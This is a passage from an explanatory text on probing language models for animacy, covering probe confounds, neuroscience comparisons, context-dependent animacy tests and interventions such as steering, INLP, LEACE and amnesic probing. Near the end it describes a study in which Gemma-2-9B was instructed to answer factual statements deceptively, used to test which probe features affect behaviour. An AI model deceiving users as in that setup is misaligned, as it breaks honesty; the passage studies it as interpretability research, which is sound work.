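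The mixing may instead have happened in the classifier. Agents are more often animate than objects are, so a classifier trained to find agents can improve its score by using animacy, even if the model represents the two properties along separate directions. Training on a set in which agents and objects are equally often animate would remove this advantage. If animacy still affected the classifier's labels, that would be better evidence that the model itself combines the two properties.

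Under either explanation, a classifier trained for one property responded to another, and a probe for animacy can do the reverse. Gregorio and colleagues found that across eleven languages, more animate nouns tend to be agents and to come earlier in the clause. A probe trained on ordinary sentences could therefore score well partly by detecting agents or nouns near the start of the clause. The neutral frame avoids this because it gives every noun the same role and position.

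The frame can't remove what the model has learned about a word's usual role. Wherever "surgeon" occurs, its hidden state might reflect that surgeons often do things in texts. Useful test nouns are animate ones that often have things done to them, such as "hostage", "victim" and "prey", and inanimate ones that often act, such as "storm", "earthquake" and "engine".

### Cows, mugs and cow-shaped mugs

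Brain researchers have had the same difficulty. Part of the human visual cortex responds differently to animals and objects, which could be because it represents animacy or only because animals look different. Bracci, Ritchie and colleagues (2019), in *The Ventral Visual Pathway Represents Animal Appearance over Animacy*, separated these explanations with nine sets of three pictures, such as a cow, a mug and a cow-shaped mug. The response to the cow-shaped mug should be more like the response to the mug if animacy matters, and more like the response to the cow if appearance matters.

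Each explanation predicts which of the 351 possible pairs of pictures should be similar. The researchers compared these predictions with people's own judgements of similarity, with the outputs of two image-recognition networks, and with brain activity in 16 people. The predictions were almost unrelated to each other (r = 0.07), so evidence for one was not automatically evidence for the other. These were the correlations for people's judgements and the two networks:

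| | Appearance | Animacy |
|---|---|---|
| People's similarity judgements | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| VGG-19 | −0.04 | 0.73 |
| GoogLeNet | −0.01 | 0.55 |

In the visual cortex, by contrast, activity fitted appearance better than animacy, even while participants were answering whether the picture showed a living animal. The front part of the region still distinguished cow-shaped mugs from cows to some extent. If the study had used only ordinary animals and objects, a classifier trained on this activity could have sorted new pictures correctly, and researchers could easily have concluded that the region represents animacy.

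The networks' results aren't clear evidence of animacy either. The networks had been trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, so they might have grouped a cow-shaped mug with an ordinary mug because both are mugs. The experiment separates animacy from appearance, but not from the other properties the two mugs share, such as size, function and often material.

In a follow-up study, *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain*, Duyck, Costantino and colleagues (2024) retrained the last two layers of AlexNet, an older image network, which makes the study somewhat similar to a probing experiment. When they labelled animal-shaped objects as animals during training, the network's grouping of test pictures correlated 0.57 with a division by appearance and 0.16 with a division by what each thing really is. When they labelled these items as objects,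 the correlations were 0.13 and 0.70. When they trained the network on only animals and ordinary objects, the correlations were 0.03 and 0.53, so it grouped the animal-shaped objects with the other objects.

A probe on the same pretrained network could thus learn either rule, depending on its training examples. Including dolls and statues in an animacy probe's training set, labelled inanimate, tests whether some linear rule can separate animacy from having a head and limbs. Keeping them all for the test set instead shows which rule the probe learns from clear cases alone. Success in the first experiment doesn't mean that a probe trained only on clear cases would learn the same rule.

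Graded animacy scores can also reflect other properties. *Untangling the Animacy Organization of Occipitotemporal Cortex* reports that an apparent scale of animacy in the visual cortex came from how closely animals resemble human faces and bodies. Thorat, Proklova and Peelen (2019), in *The nature of the animacy organization in human ventral temporal cortex*, found that two properties explained separate parts of the scale and together explained all of it: how far people regard an animal as an agent, and how easily its looks identify it as an animal. A probe direction that ranks nouns in the order of the animacy hierarchy could likewise be the sum of two or three simpler properties.

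### Animacy as a cluster of properties

One reply is that animacy may just be the cluster of being alive, being sentient, moving by oneself and acting on purpose, with nothing further for a probe to find. A probe that detects the cluster would then be detecting animacy, and these rules would not really be rivals.

Human judgements give this some support. In *Disentangling five dimensions of animacy in human brain and behaviour*, participants rated how animate each picture was, and being alive and having agency explained more of their ratings than some of the other properties. Participants also agreed less about what was animate than about any of the narrower properties except agency. One would expect this if people judge animacy by combining several properties and each person weights them somewhat differently.

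The reply works if the claim is that hidden states distinguish what people generally call animate from what they don't, and if the probe's scores also follow human ratings on borderline cases. Such a probe might put "oak" and "ghost" between "surgeon" and "spanner". Under most definitions, scoring against yes-or-no labels would count at least one of these as an error, although people give similar middling ratings to plants and imaginary beings on a scale of living things.

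If the probe follows only one property, the reply changes the claim. A probe that labels people animate but not horses detects humans, and calling this animacy would lead readers to expect the wrong results for animals. The reply also fails if a researcher has defined animacy as being alive and sentient, because labeling companies animate is then a mistake. Properties in the cluster can also differ in whether they explain activity within a single system. In the brain recordings from the picture study, every property except being alive explained a significant part of the activity, although dictionaries usually define "animate" as living.

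Even if animacy is a cluster of properties, not everything that occurs alongside it belongs to the cluster. Sentience is plausibly part of being animate, but being a common word, a concrete noun or a frequent grammatical subject is not, so a probe that relies on these can't be said to detect the cluster. Having a head and limbs is harder to classify, because most animals have them but jellyfish don't, and some inanimate objects, such as dolls, have them too.

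Researchers have to choose the property before they train a probe, so a probing experiment can't discover the boundaries of the model's own categories. Belinkov warns that this can bias the conclusions. A partial remedy is to train separate probes for "human", "alive" and "acts on purpose" on the same hidden states and test them on the same edge cases. If the probe for "human" works much better than the one for animacy, the broader label was probably a poor choice.

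Belinkov also mentions a 2020 study by Michael, Botha and Tenney in which an algorithm formed its own categories while learning to predict another property. One of these categories corresponded to personhood, which is narrower than animacy. Researchers still have to choose the property that the algorithm predicts, so the method reduces the influence of their choice without removing it.

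## The same noun, animate in one sentence and inanimate in another

The experiments on held-out nouns give each word type the same label in every sentence, so "peanut" is always inanimate and "tiger" is always animate. With neutral frames or averaged hidden states, a probe can therefore show only that hidden states reflect a word's usual animacy.

Hanna and colleagues call a word's usual animacy type-level and the animacy of the individual in the sentence token-level. The two differ only when the individual is atypical of its kind, such as a peanut that falls in love in a story or a plastic tiger, which is not alive.

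### Reading the probe before and after the deciding words

To test the probe further, a researcher can train it on ordinary nouns in neutral frames, as before, and then apply it unchanged to one noun in contexts that reverse its animacy. The researcher computes the score w · h + b at the noun before the model has processed the words that determine its animacy, and again afterwards.

In a left-to-right model such as GPT-2 or Llama, "afterwards" has to mean a later mention. The hidden state of "peanut" in "The peanut sang" is exactly the same as in "The peanut fell", because no later word can affect it. Suppose the researcher writes three stories with the same beginning and the same end:

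1. "A woman saw a peanut. The peanut had fallen out of a bag, and the woman picked up the peanut."
2. "A woman saw a peanut. Next to the peanut, a girl was singing about a boy, and the woman picked up the peanut."
3. "A woman saw a peanut. The peanut was singing about a girl, and the woman picked up the peanut."

The first "peanut" must get the same score in all three. The score at the last "peanut" depends on what the probe direction tracks:

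| The direction tracks | Story 1 | Story 2 | Story 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the word type | inanimate | inanimate | inanimate |
| the surrounding words | inanimate | animate | animate |
| the individual | inanimate | inanimate | animate |

The test depends on the second story because "singing" occurs mostly in text about people, and attention can carry traces of it into the hidden states of later words. If the last "peanut" scores as animate in both the second and the third story, the probe is probably picking up these traces, and the result doesn't show that the model connects the singing with the peanut.

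Real scores are unlikely to divide neatly at zero. The probe's boundary was fitted to neutral frames, and stories might shift the scores of all nouns up or down together, so it is safer to measure the change against other nouns in the same position. If "sailor" scores 4 at the end of the first story, "peanut" scores −4 in the same position, and the singing peanut scores −2, the third story has moved "peanut" a quarter of the way toward "sailor". A partial shift needn't be a mistake by the model, since the character is both a peanut and in love, and predicting the next word may require both facts.

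If the score doesn't change, the probe direction tracks only the word's usual animacy. The model might still represent the peanut as animate along a different direction, or in the hidden state of another token, such as a pronoun that refers to it.

### Single occurrences of "London" and "tiger"

Two studies of BERT-type models come close to this test. The first is *A Method for Studying Semantic Construal in Grammatical Constructions* (2023), in which Chronis, Mahowald and Erk trained mappings from vectors for word types to features that people associate with those words, then applied the mappings to single occurrences. The mappings could easily have failed there, because the training data contained nothing about individual sentences. To check, they took pairs of occurrences of the same noun and compared the similarity of the predicted features with how closely WordNet relates the two senses.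 The correlation was about 0.4 for the best mappings, one of them linear, and no higher for BERT's own hidden states. So a rule learned from word types can carry over to occurrences without losing much of the information that distinguishes them.

Chronis and colleagues also found that a noun's predicted features were more agentive when it was the subject of a sentence than when it was the object. Context therefore affected the predictions, but agentivity is only correlated with animacy.

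The second study, Ranganathan, Jha and colleagues (2025), in *semantic-features*, compares "I sent London the letter" with "I sent the letter to London". In the first sentence London has to be someone who can receive a letter, while in the second it can be a city. The mapping, this time a small neural network, predicts how people would rate a word on a scale from 0 to 6. These are the predictions for "London" from BERT's eighth layer:

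| Feature | "sent London the letter" | "sent the letter to London" |
|---|---|---|
| Moves like a living thing | 1.19 | 0.43 |
| Has human-like intentions | 0.89 | 0.48 |
| Talks | 0.68 | 0.13 |
| Has a fixed location | 1.83 | 3.43 |
| Brings a setting to mind | 2.59 | 4.43 |

The features shift in the expected direction, but even as the recipient of a letter, London looks more like a place than a person. Ranganathan and colleagues repeated the comparison with 450 sentence pairs and three models. Person features were higher in the first construction for 33 of the 36 combinations of model and layer.

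However, the 450 pairs contain only 15 names, such as "Jordan" and "Dakota", all chosen because they can name either a place or a person. BERT may only be distinguishing between two familiar senses of a word, as it might with "bat", whereas "peanut" has no familiar animate sense.

In *Linguistic structure dictates the neural encoding of animacy in human language*, Krogh and Pylkkänen (2026) recorded the magnetic fields of 29 people's brains as they read. They trained classifiers on recordings for single words, mostly animals and locations, and tested them on the same words in phrases. The classifiers distinguished "tiger" from "valley" when the word was the head of its phrase, as "tiger" is in "valley tiger", but not when it only modified another noun, as in "tiger valley". In "plastic tiger", they detected that the whole phrase was inanimate but found no trace of the usual animacy of "tiger".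 These results come from a conference abstract, and failing to detect a signal in noisy recordings is weaker evidence than detecting one.

The design would suit a language model well. "Plastic" comes before "tiger", so it can affect the hidden state of "tiger" even in a left-to-right model, and the researcher can compare the probe's score for "plastic tiger" with its score for "Arabian tiger". "Plastic surgeon" is a good control because the surgeon is still animate. If its score falls as far as the score for "plastic tiger", the probe is reacting to the word "plastic". The "tiger valley" half of the design works less well in a left-to-right model, because "valley" comes too late to affect the hidden state of "tiger".

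### Stories about a peanut in love

Most of the evidence on animacy in context comes from models' output. Hanna and colleagues tested ten models released between 2019 and 2023: four sizes of GPT-2, three of OPT and three of the first LLaMA, the largest with 30 billion parameters.

Hanna and colleagues first tested ordinary animacy, using 2,000 pairs of sentences from a published benchmark. In half of the pairs the subject differs, as in "Naomi had cleaned a fork" and "That book had cleaned a fork". The other half are passive sentences, such as "Lisa was kissed by the boys" and "Lisa was kissed by the blouses". A model gets a pair right if it gives the sensible sentence the higher probability. Accuracy was over 80 per cent on the first kind, and some models beat the human score of about 87 per cent. On the passives it was around 80 per cent, and the human score was 86 per cent. Information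 about which verbs usually go with which nouns would be enough to score this well, so they tested the models on stories next.

The stories came from experiments that Nieuwland and van Berkum published in 2006. They had measured people's N400, an electrical response of the brain that is stronger when a word fits its context badly, during short Dutch stories about things that behave like people. For the language models, Hanna and colleagues translated the stories into English and replaced the N400 with surprisal,

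surprisal = −log₂ p(word | preceding text).

A word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. Earlier studies had found that a word's surprisal correlates with the N400 it produces.

In the repetition experiment, each of 60 stories had a version with an ordinary character and a version with an object. In one, a nurse comforts either a sailor or an oar after a boating accident. People's N400 was high at the first mention of the oar, but by the third mention it was statistically indistinguishable from their response to the sailor. The models' surprisal was also much higher for the objects at first, then fell steeply for both. But at the third mention, surprisal was still significantly higher for the objects in most models, and only the largest showed no difference. By the fifth mention, the difference had disappeared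 in more of the large models.

This is poor evidence that the models came to treat the oar as animate, because repetition alone also makes "oar" easier to predict. Transformers have attention heads, called induction heads, that specialise in copying from earlier text.

The context experiment avoids the problem by measuring a word that hasn't occurred before. In one of its 60 stories, a diamond tells a girl that he likes to eat erasers and sing songs, and the last part describes the diamond as either "foolish" or "valuable". Without the story, the models assigned higher probability to adjectives like "valuable" after "The diamond was quite". With it, average surprisal was much lower for adjectives like "foolish" in every model, and large models assigned higher probability to the adjective that fit the story in over 90 per cent of cases. People's N400 responses showed the same pattern.

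A third experiment, based on 120 English stories that Boudewyn and colleagues used in 2019, shows the limits of this adaptation. In one story, a peanut has a big smile and is then amazed at winning the jackpot. Another version replaces the peanut with a fellow. In the peanut version, people's N400 dropped sharply between the first clue, the smile, and the second, the amazement. The models' surprisal dropped only slightly, and at the second clue it was still significantly higher for the peanut than for the fellow. The gap was smaller in larger models, but Hanna and colleagues warn against reading this as more human-like processing, because larger models assign lower surprisal to text in general.

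### Whether the models need the peanut at all

One weakness of the context experiment is that a story full of singing, smiling and being crazy about someone might make "in love" more likely whatever the subject of the next sentence. Michaelov, Coulson and Bergen (2023) studied this possibility in *Can Peanuts Fall in Love with Distributional Semantics?*, using the original Dutch stories and six Dutch models. Without a story, all six models assigned a higher probability to "The peanut was salted" than to "The peanut was in love". With the story, the difference disappeared in four models and reversed in the other two, both versions of GPT-2.

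Michaelov and colleagues also tried a much cruder method. It averages the static vectors of the preceding words and measures how close the final word's vector is to that average, without tracking who did what. Hanna and colleagues cite it as a model that can reproduce the effect while ignoring the object in the story. A direct test would be to change the story so that a girl who owns the diamond does the singing and smiling. If a model still predicted "foolish" for the diamond, its prediction would be based on the mood of the text.

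Hanna and colleagues reduced the context instead. They made 10,000 sentence beginnings with a single clue, such as "The chair spoke and began to", and looked at the probabilities the model gave to all possible next tokens. Call this distribution O. They compared it with two others: I, which follows "The chair began to", and A, which follows the same words about a person, such as "The woman began to". The measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

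D(A‖O) = Σ A(t) log [A(t) / O(t)],

summed over all tokens t. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ.

In every model, D(A‖O) was smaller than D(A‖I), so one verb was enough to make the predictions more like those for a person. O was closer to A than to I in the OPT models and, by a small margin, in LLaMA. Verbs for mental acts had a somewhat stronger effect than verbs for physical ones. The most likely continuations of "The kilt commented and started to" included "walk" and "laugh", but the most likely continuation of "The telephone sighed and began to" was "ring".

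With only one clue, the mood of a story is much less able to explain the result. A similar explanation is still possible, because "spoke" could raise the probability of "laugh" directly, whatever the subject. The telephone example at least shows that the noun still matters.

### Newer models

Later behavioural studies cover newer models, but mostly with nouns that keep their usual animacy. In *Beyond Binary Animacy*, Li, Cong and Francis (2025) looked at how English speakers choose between passive and active relative clauses. Speakers usually use the passive for a person, as in "the man who's being punched by the woman", but are more willing to use the active for an object, as in "the sandbag that the woman is punching". Five speakers chose the passive 96 per cent of the time when both nouns were animate, and 63 per cent when something animate acted on something inanimate.

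When Li and colleagues prompted models to pick the more natural sentence, GPT-4o-mini came closest to these speakers, and its rates of passives correlated 0.98 with theirs. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the active almost every time, and DeepSeek-R1's choices differed little according to whether the thing acted on was a person or an object. The correlation of 0.98 compares only four numbers, one for each combination of animate and inanimate nouns. The prompt also made the passive option 1 and the active option 2, so a model biased towards answering "2" would seem to prefer actives. The method made a large difference for DistilGPT-2, which accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in the speakers' choices when measured by surprisal and 12 per cent when prompted.

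Ranaldi, Pucci and Zanzotto (2024), in *Animate, or Inanimate, That is the Question for Large Language Models*, returned to the stories about objects and asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several Llama 2 and Mistral models to rate their surprise from 0 to 30. The ratings for the objects started high and fell towards those for ordinary characters, and only the largest models showed no difference by the third mention. This is very similar to the surprisal results, but the two measures aren't interchangeable. A model can give a low surprise rating to a word it assigned a low probability, because it has learned how readers react to fairy tales.

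In 2026, Punzo and colleagues tested GPT-2 small and three newer models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. A model passed on a pair such as "The bridge was inspected by the" and "The bridge was flooded by the" if it favoured nouns for people after the first and nouns for things after the second. The newer models passed on 45 to 50 per cent of 9,532 pairs, no better than GPT-2 small. Guessing would give 25 per cent. The criterion is strict, since a model with a general preference for people would fail even if the verb shifted its predictions in the right direction. The test also concerns the noun that comes next, while the bridge is inanimate in both sentences.

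### When output and probe disagree

The model's behaviour shows that clues about an individual's animacy change its predictions, which a probe in neutral frames can't show. But it doesn't show that the probe direction has anything to do with the change. When a model computes the word after "The peanut was", attention can draw directly on "singing" and "crazy about her", so "in love" can become likely without any change in the hidden state of "peanut". Even if the probe's score for "peanut" rises in the same stories in which "in love" becomes more likely, the story could be causing both.

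A probe can also fail where the model behaves sensibly. Hanna and colleagues' short sentences guarantee such a case. In "The chair spoke and began to", the verb comes after the noun, so the hidden state of "chair" is identical to the one in "The chair began to". A probe applied to "chair" must give both the same score, yet the models' predictions differ. The information that this chair can speak has to be at "spoke" or a later token, so the probe isn't wrong about the hidden state of "chair".

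Something similar happened with BERT on real text. For *Living Machines* (2020), Coll Ardanuy, Wilson and colleagues collected 593 sentences about machines from nineteenth-century books. In 201 of them the machine counts as animate, for example because the writer gives it feelings. Even people found animacy hard to judge in these sentences. On a first batch, annotators often disagreed completely, especially about comparisons such as servants who work "like mere machines", and they reached reasonable agreement only after writing detailed guidelines.

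Coll Ardanuy and colleagues compared classifiers with a method that uses BERT's own predictions. It hides the machine word, asks BERT what could fill the gap, and looks up whether the suggestions are living things. For "And why should one say that the machine does not live?", BERT's first suggestions were "man" and "person". These are F1 scores out of 100, averaged over the two classes:

| Method | Folk tales and other stories | Machines |
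|---|---|---|
| BERT classifier, given only the noun phrase | 94.9 | 70.6 |
| BERT classifier, given a few neighbouring words too | 92.9 | 70.8 |
| BERT's guesses for the hidden word, with neighbouring sentences | 80.6 | 76.8 |

In stories, where most things have their usual animacy, the word alone is nearly enough to classify it, and hiding the word makes results worse. For machines, hiding the word gives better results, and a version of BERT with extra training on books from before 1850 scored 78.6. BERT's predictions therefore reflected something about these sentences that the classifiers had missed.

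The classifiers were fine-tuned versions of BERT, not linear probes on frozen hidden states, so this case is closely related to linear probing but isn't an example of it. The word-only classifier also did better than one might expect, given that it can't distinguish two sentences about the same machine. This may be because some machine words are used figuratively more often than others. *On Classification with Large Language Models in Cultural Analytics* (2024) lists specific terms such as "steam engine" and "dynamo" among the signs of literal use.

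If a probe fails on singing peanuts while the model's output adapts, a researcher could train a second probe on later mentions in stories, labelled by whether the individual is animate in the story. The training set should include people and objects that behave normally in the same stories, so that the probe can't succeed by detecting fairy tales, and the test nouns should again be new. If the second probe succeeds, the hidden states encode the individual's animacy linearly, but along a different direction from the word's usual animacy. If it also fails, the researcher can try other tokens or a non-linear probe. The model may also predict "in love" from "singing" without ever representing whether the peanut is animate.

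## Changing the hidden state to test whether the model uses the feature

Rewriting a story about a peanut changes the hidden state of "peanut" and much else that the model computes. To test whether a prediction depends on that hidden state, a researcher has to keep the text the same, change the hidden state partway through the model's run, and let the later layers compute the output from it.

### Why a probe can find what the model ignores

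Belinkov considers the disconnect between the probe and the model a main limitation of probing. Training the probe does not involve the model's own task, so the probe may find information that the model never uses to make predictions.

A little algebra shows how this could happen. Apart from some rescaling, each later module starts by multiplying the hidden state by matrices of weights. If M is one of these matrices, and w is a direction for which Mw = 0, then

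M(h + αw) = Mh

for any number α, so moving a noun along w makes no difference to the result. If this were true of every later matrix, animate and inanimate nouns could lie far apart along w without any effect on the output. In practice, a model is more likely to respond weakly to a direction than not at all.

A probe can detect a property that the model didn't need for its task. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) tested this with control datasets, in which every example has the same value of some property. If all the training sentences have the same tense, for instance, tense can't help the model with its task. The paper used such datasets for tense and for the grammatical number of the subject and of the object. Probes for these properties performed about equally well whether or not the model had needed the property during training.

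Nobody can make a realistic control dataset for animacy in a language model, because animacy helps to predict the next word in almost any English text. The model probably uses animacy somewhere, but it may not use the direction that a probe finds at a particular layer and token.

### Nudging a hidden state towards the right answer

In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) used probes to change the internal states of a recurrent language model. They studied subject–verb agreement, which is difficult when another noun comes between the subject and the verb, as in "the estimate of the economists suggests". Their probes predicted from these states whether the verb should be singular or plural.

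The researchers stopped the network just after the subject, applied the probes, and changed the states slightly to reduce the probes' error. For a logistic regression with the loss described earlier, a step of this kind is

h′ = h + η(y − p)w,

where y is the correct label, p is the probe's probability and η sets the size of the step (they used 0.5). The state moves along the probe direction, and it moves further the more wrong the probe is. The network then processed the rest of the sentence as usual.

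On ordinary sentences, the share in which the network gave the correct verb a higher probability than the incorrect one rose from 78.1 to 85.4 per cent. On nonsense sentences with the same structure, it rose from 70.7 to 75.6 per cent. The first increase amounts to only three of 41 sentences, and the second to 18 of 369. Changing the hidden state had little effect on the probabilities of other words.

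The researchers supplied the correct label, so the network hadn't become better at agreement by itself. But moving the hidden state along the probe direction couldn't have helped if the network had ignored that direction. Giulianelli and colleagues concluded that probes can pick up features that a model really uses. A comparison with random changes of the same size would have strengthened the evidence.

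### Erasing what a linear classifier can use

Instead of correcting a property, a researcher can remove it. If w is the probe direction scaled to length 1, then w · h is how far the hidden state lies along it, and

h′ = h − (w · h)w

takes that part away. This is a projection. Afterwards w · h′ = 0 for every noun, so the original probe gives them all the same score.

A new probe trained on the changed states will often still succeed. Suppose each hidden state has only two numbers. The first averages 2 for animate nouns and −2 for inanimate ones, and the second is half the first plus some random noise. The best probe uses only the first number, because the second adds no further information about animacy. Projecting out the probe's direction, w = (1, 0), sets the first number to zero, but the second still averages 1 for animate nouns and −1 for inanimate ones, so a new probe can use that difference.

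In iterative null-space projection (INLP), the researcher trains a probe, projects its direction out of all the hidden states, trains a new probe on what remains, and repeats this until the probes do no better on held-out nouns than always giving the most common label. The nouns have to be held out because a probe with 4,096 numbers per noun may still fit its training nouns long after no pattern that generalizes is left.

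*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to make animacy undetectable to linear classifiers in one step. The method relies on the fact that if the animate and inanimate nouns have the same average hidden state, no linear classifier can achieve a lower average loss than the best constant guess. Replacing every noun's score w · h + b with the average score of its class can't increase the average loss, because the loss is convex. If the two classes have the same average hidden state, their average scores are also equal, so after the replacement every noun has the same score, which is a constant guess.

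Let δ be the average animate state minus the average inanimate state, μ the average of all the states and Σ their covariance matrix, which describes how the numbers in the hidden state vary together. For a property with two values, the LEACE formula is

h′ = h − δ × [δᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)] / [δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ].

The fraction is a single number for each noun, and its average is exactly 1 higher for animate nouns than for inanimate ones, so the subtraction makes the average hidden states of the two groups equal. Many other changes would also do this, including an orthogonal projection that removes δ, but LEACE changes the hidden states the least, measured by average squared distance.

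The guarantee covers only the data used to estimate δ and Σ. With 160 nouns and 4,096 dimensions, these estimates are poor, and Σ has no inverse, so the method uses a substitute. A linear probe might still detect some information about animacy in the hidden states of other nouns, and a non-linear classifier might detect it even in those of the same nouns.

### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues used INLP to measure how much BERT depends on six linguistic properties. They trained linear classifiers on 100,000 tokens, removed each property from BERT's last layer, and measured how often BERT still predicted the correct word. Before any removal, its accuracy was 94 per cent. As a comparison, they removed the same number of random directions as INLP had from BERT's 768-dimensional hidden states.

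| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

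Probes find the start of a phrase with 85 per cent accuracy, compared with 59 per cent for always giving the more common answer, yet removing this information did no harm. Removing information about the 12 parts of speech lowered the model's accuracy by 32 points, far more than random removal did. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the damage caused by removal (the correlation had a magnitude of about 0.09). With only six properties, a correlation would have to be nearly 0.9 to be statistically significant, so the two clear counterexamples are better evidence than this figure.

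The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret because INLP removed 738 of the 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random did nearly as much damage.

The 94 per cent baseline is high because BERT had the word in its input. Elazar and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the word hidden, so that BERT had to predict it from context. Accuracy before removal was 57 to 58 per cent. Removing information about the 12 parts of speech lowered it to 33 per cent, while removing information about the start or end of a phrase lowered it by about one percentage point.

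The drop in accuracy also varied greatly between types of word. When the word was hidden from the model, removing information about the 12 parts of speech lowered accuracy from 82 to 17 per cent on determiners such as "the", but only from 43 to 34 per cent on nouns. An experiment on animacy should therefore measure predictions that ought to depend on animacy, because an average over all words could conceal a large effect on a few verbs.

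Giulianelli and colleagues' probe found a feature that the model used. That doesn't conflict with this finding, in which probes of a different model found features it apparently didn't use. Belinkov also cites a 2021 study by Lovering and colleagues in which a model's predictions followed a property more closely when the property was easier to extract, as measured by description length. A probe's score may therefore be a useful hint about whether a model uses a feature, but it can't replace the intervention.

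### An intervention for animacy

Suppose the researcher trains the hypothetical animacy probe on a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, and again scales its direction w to length 1. Replacing a noun's hidden state with

h′ = h + αw

is called steering. A large enough α will make the probe label any noun animate, but this follows from the formula and shows nothing about the model. The evidence has to come from the model's output.

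The researcher could run the model on "The hammer by the door" and record its preference between two verbs:

S = log p(sneezed) − log p(rusted).

The words "by the door" separate the noun from the verb so that a change to "hammer" can affect the verb only if attention in the later layers carries the change to "door", where the model predicts the next word. If the verb came straight after the noun, steering at a late layer might make "sneezed" more likely merely because w resembles that word's output vector.

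The next choice is how far to move the state. If animate and inanimate nouns lie on average 6 units apart along w, then α = 6 puts "hammer" about where an animate noun would be, and α = −6 does the reverse for "nurse". The results might look like this:

| Noun | S, no change | S, moved 6 units along w | S, moved 6 units in random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 3.0 | −0.4 | 2.9 |
| hammer | −2.5 | 0.8 | −2.4 |

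In this invented example, steering "hammer" raises the log-odds of "sneezed" over "rusted" by 3.3, which is 60 per cent of the gap between "hammer" and "nurse". This multiplies the odds by about 27. If 99 random directions are also tested, a w that is no better than a random direction has a 1 in 100 chance of having a larger effect than all of them.

Random directions are an easy comparison to beat. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine similarity between two random directions is typically about 1/64 in magnitude, so a random direction hardly overlaps with any given direction the model uses. A harder comparison would use directions from probes trained on arbitrary groupings of categories, such as birds and vehicles against relatives and furniture. If these directions shift S just as much as the animacy direction does, the effect isn't specific to animacy.

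One pair of verbs isn't enough, because "rusted" suits only metal things and "apologised" suits people but not other animals. With about twenty verbs for animate things and twenty for inanimate things, the researcher can see whether steering raises the probability of all the animate verbs or only those that suit people. This also helps to distinguish a rule for "animate" from a rule for "human". The nouns should be held out from the probe's training, and the results should be averaged for each noun.

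Steering shows whether later layers respond to pushing the state along w, while erasure shows whether the model depends on w in ordinary sentences. In the example, S differs by 5.5 between "nurse" and "hammer", and erasing animacy from both should shrink that gap. Both experiments are worth doing because steering could cause a response that never occurs in ordinary sentences, and erasure could have no effect because the model has the same information elsewhere.

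### When an intervention changes too much

A projection removes whatever lies along w, which may include more than animacy. Suppose the hidden state contains an animacy feature a and a concreteness feature c, and that in the training nouns they always agree: both are 1 for animate nouns and −1 for inanimate ones. The probe will weight them equally, so w = (1, 1)/√2, and the projection gives

(a, c) → ((a − c)/2, (c − a)/2).

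Every training noun ends up at (0, 0), so both features are gone. If the model uses only concreteness, its predictions will get worse, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the model uses animacy.

This problem can arise without a perfect correlation. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe is likely to use other features even when the concept's own features would be enough for perfect accuracy, because a correlated feature can widen the margin between the classes and training favors a wider margin. They showed that erasure based on such a probe can leave some of the concept behind and, in the worst case, destroy every feature the model needs for its task. Their experiments on artificial and real text agreed with the theory.

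Elazar and colleagues tested whether erasing a property from BERT's hidden state also removed other information. After the erasure, they gave BERT's output step the correct label for each word and retrained that step. Accuracy recovered fully for the 12 parts of speech but only to 74 per cent for grammatical relations, so erasing grammatical relations must have removed other information too. Full recovery doesn't prove that nothing else was lost, because adding the labels and retraining raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points even when nothing had been erased.

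For animacy, the first remedy is to train the probe on nouns that are matched for concreteness and include dolls, statues and companies. The direction is then less likely to encode concreteness or other properties that correlate with animacy. After erasing the direction, the researcher can check whether probes for concreteness and frequency are as accurate as before.

A large change can also produce a hidden state unlike any that the model computes from real text. If α is 60 instead of 6, "sneezed" may become more likely along with many other words, because the later layers weren't trained on such states. The researcher should try a range of values and check that the model still writes sensible text. An effect that appears at α = 3 and grows steadily up to 6 is more convincing than one that appears only at 60.

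Another way to stay within the normal range is to copy a value from a real noun. With a unit vector w, the swap

h′ = h_hammer + (w · h_nurse − w · h_hammer)w

gives "hammer" exactly the position along w that "nurse" has, and leaves everything at right angles to w unchanged. Each part of the new state is normal by itself, though the combination may still be unusual.

### Directions that carry only part of the effect

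In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) divided a probe direction into parts to see which ones affect behaviour. They told Gemma-2-9B, a 2024 model, to respond deceptively to factual statements with "True" or "False". Their probe separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.98.

To divide it, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a small number of directions from a long list (here 16,384), called features. They ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe direction, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The two top-100 lists had only 12 features in common, although chance would predict fewer than one. They then removed 16 features at a time and counted how many answers changed:

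| What they removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% |
| Features that contributed most to the probe's scores in practice | 17.6% |
| Features high on both lists | 12.1% |
| Features best aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| Random features | 0.8% |

The model still answered "True" or "False" every time. The size of the change doesn't explain the differences, because removing the best-aligned features took away 13.9 per cent of the hidden state's length, and removing the features on both lists took away only 5.7 per cent.

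The paper's title suggests a stronger conclusion than these results support. The whole probe direction does affect the model's answers, more than any of the groups of 16 features does. Tiwari and colleagues found that alignment with the probe is a poor guide to which parts of the direction matter, since a feature can align closely with the probe but rarely be active. The evidence comes from one model, one layer and one task. An animacy direction could similarly be a sum of "human", "alive" and "often a subject", and the model might use only one of them when choosing a verb.

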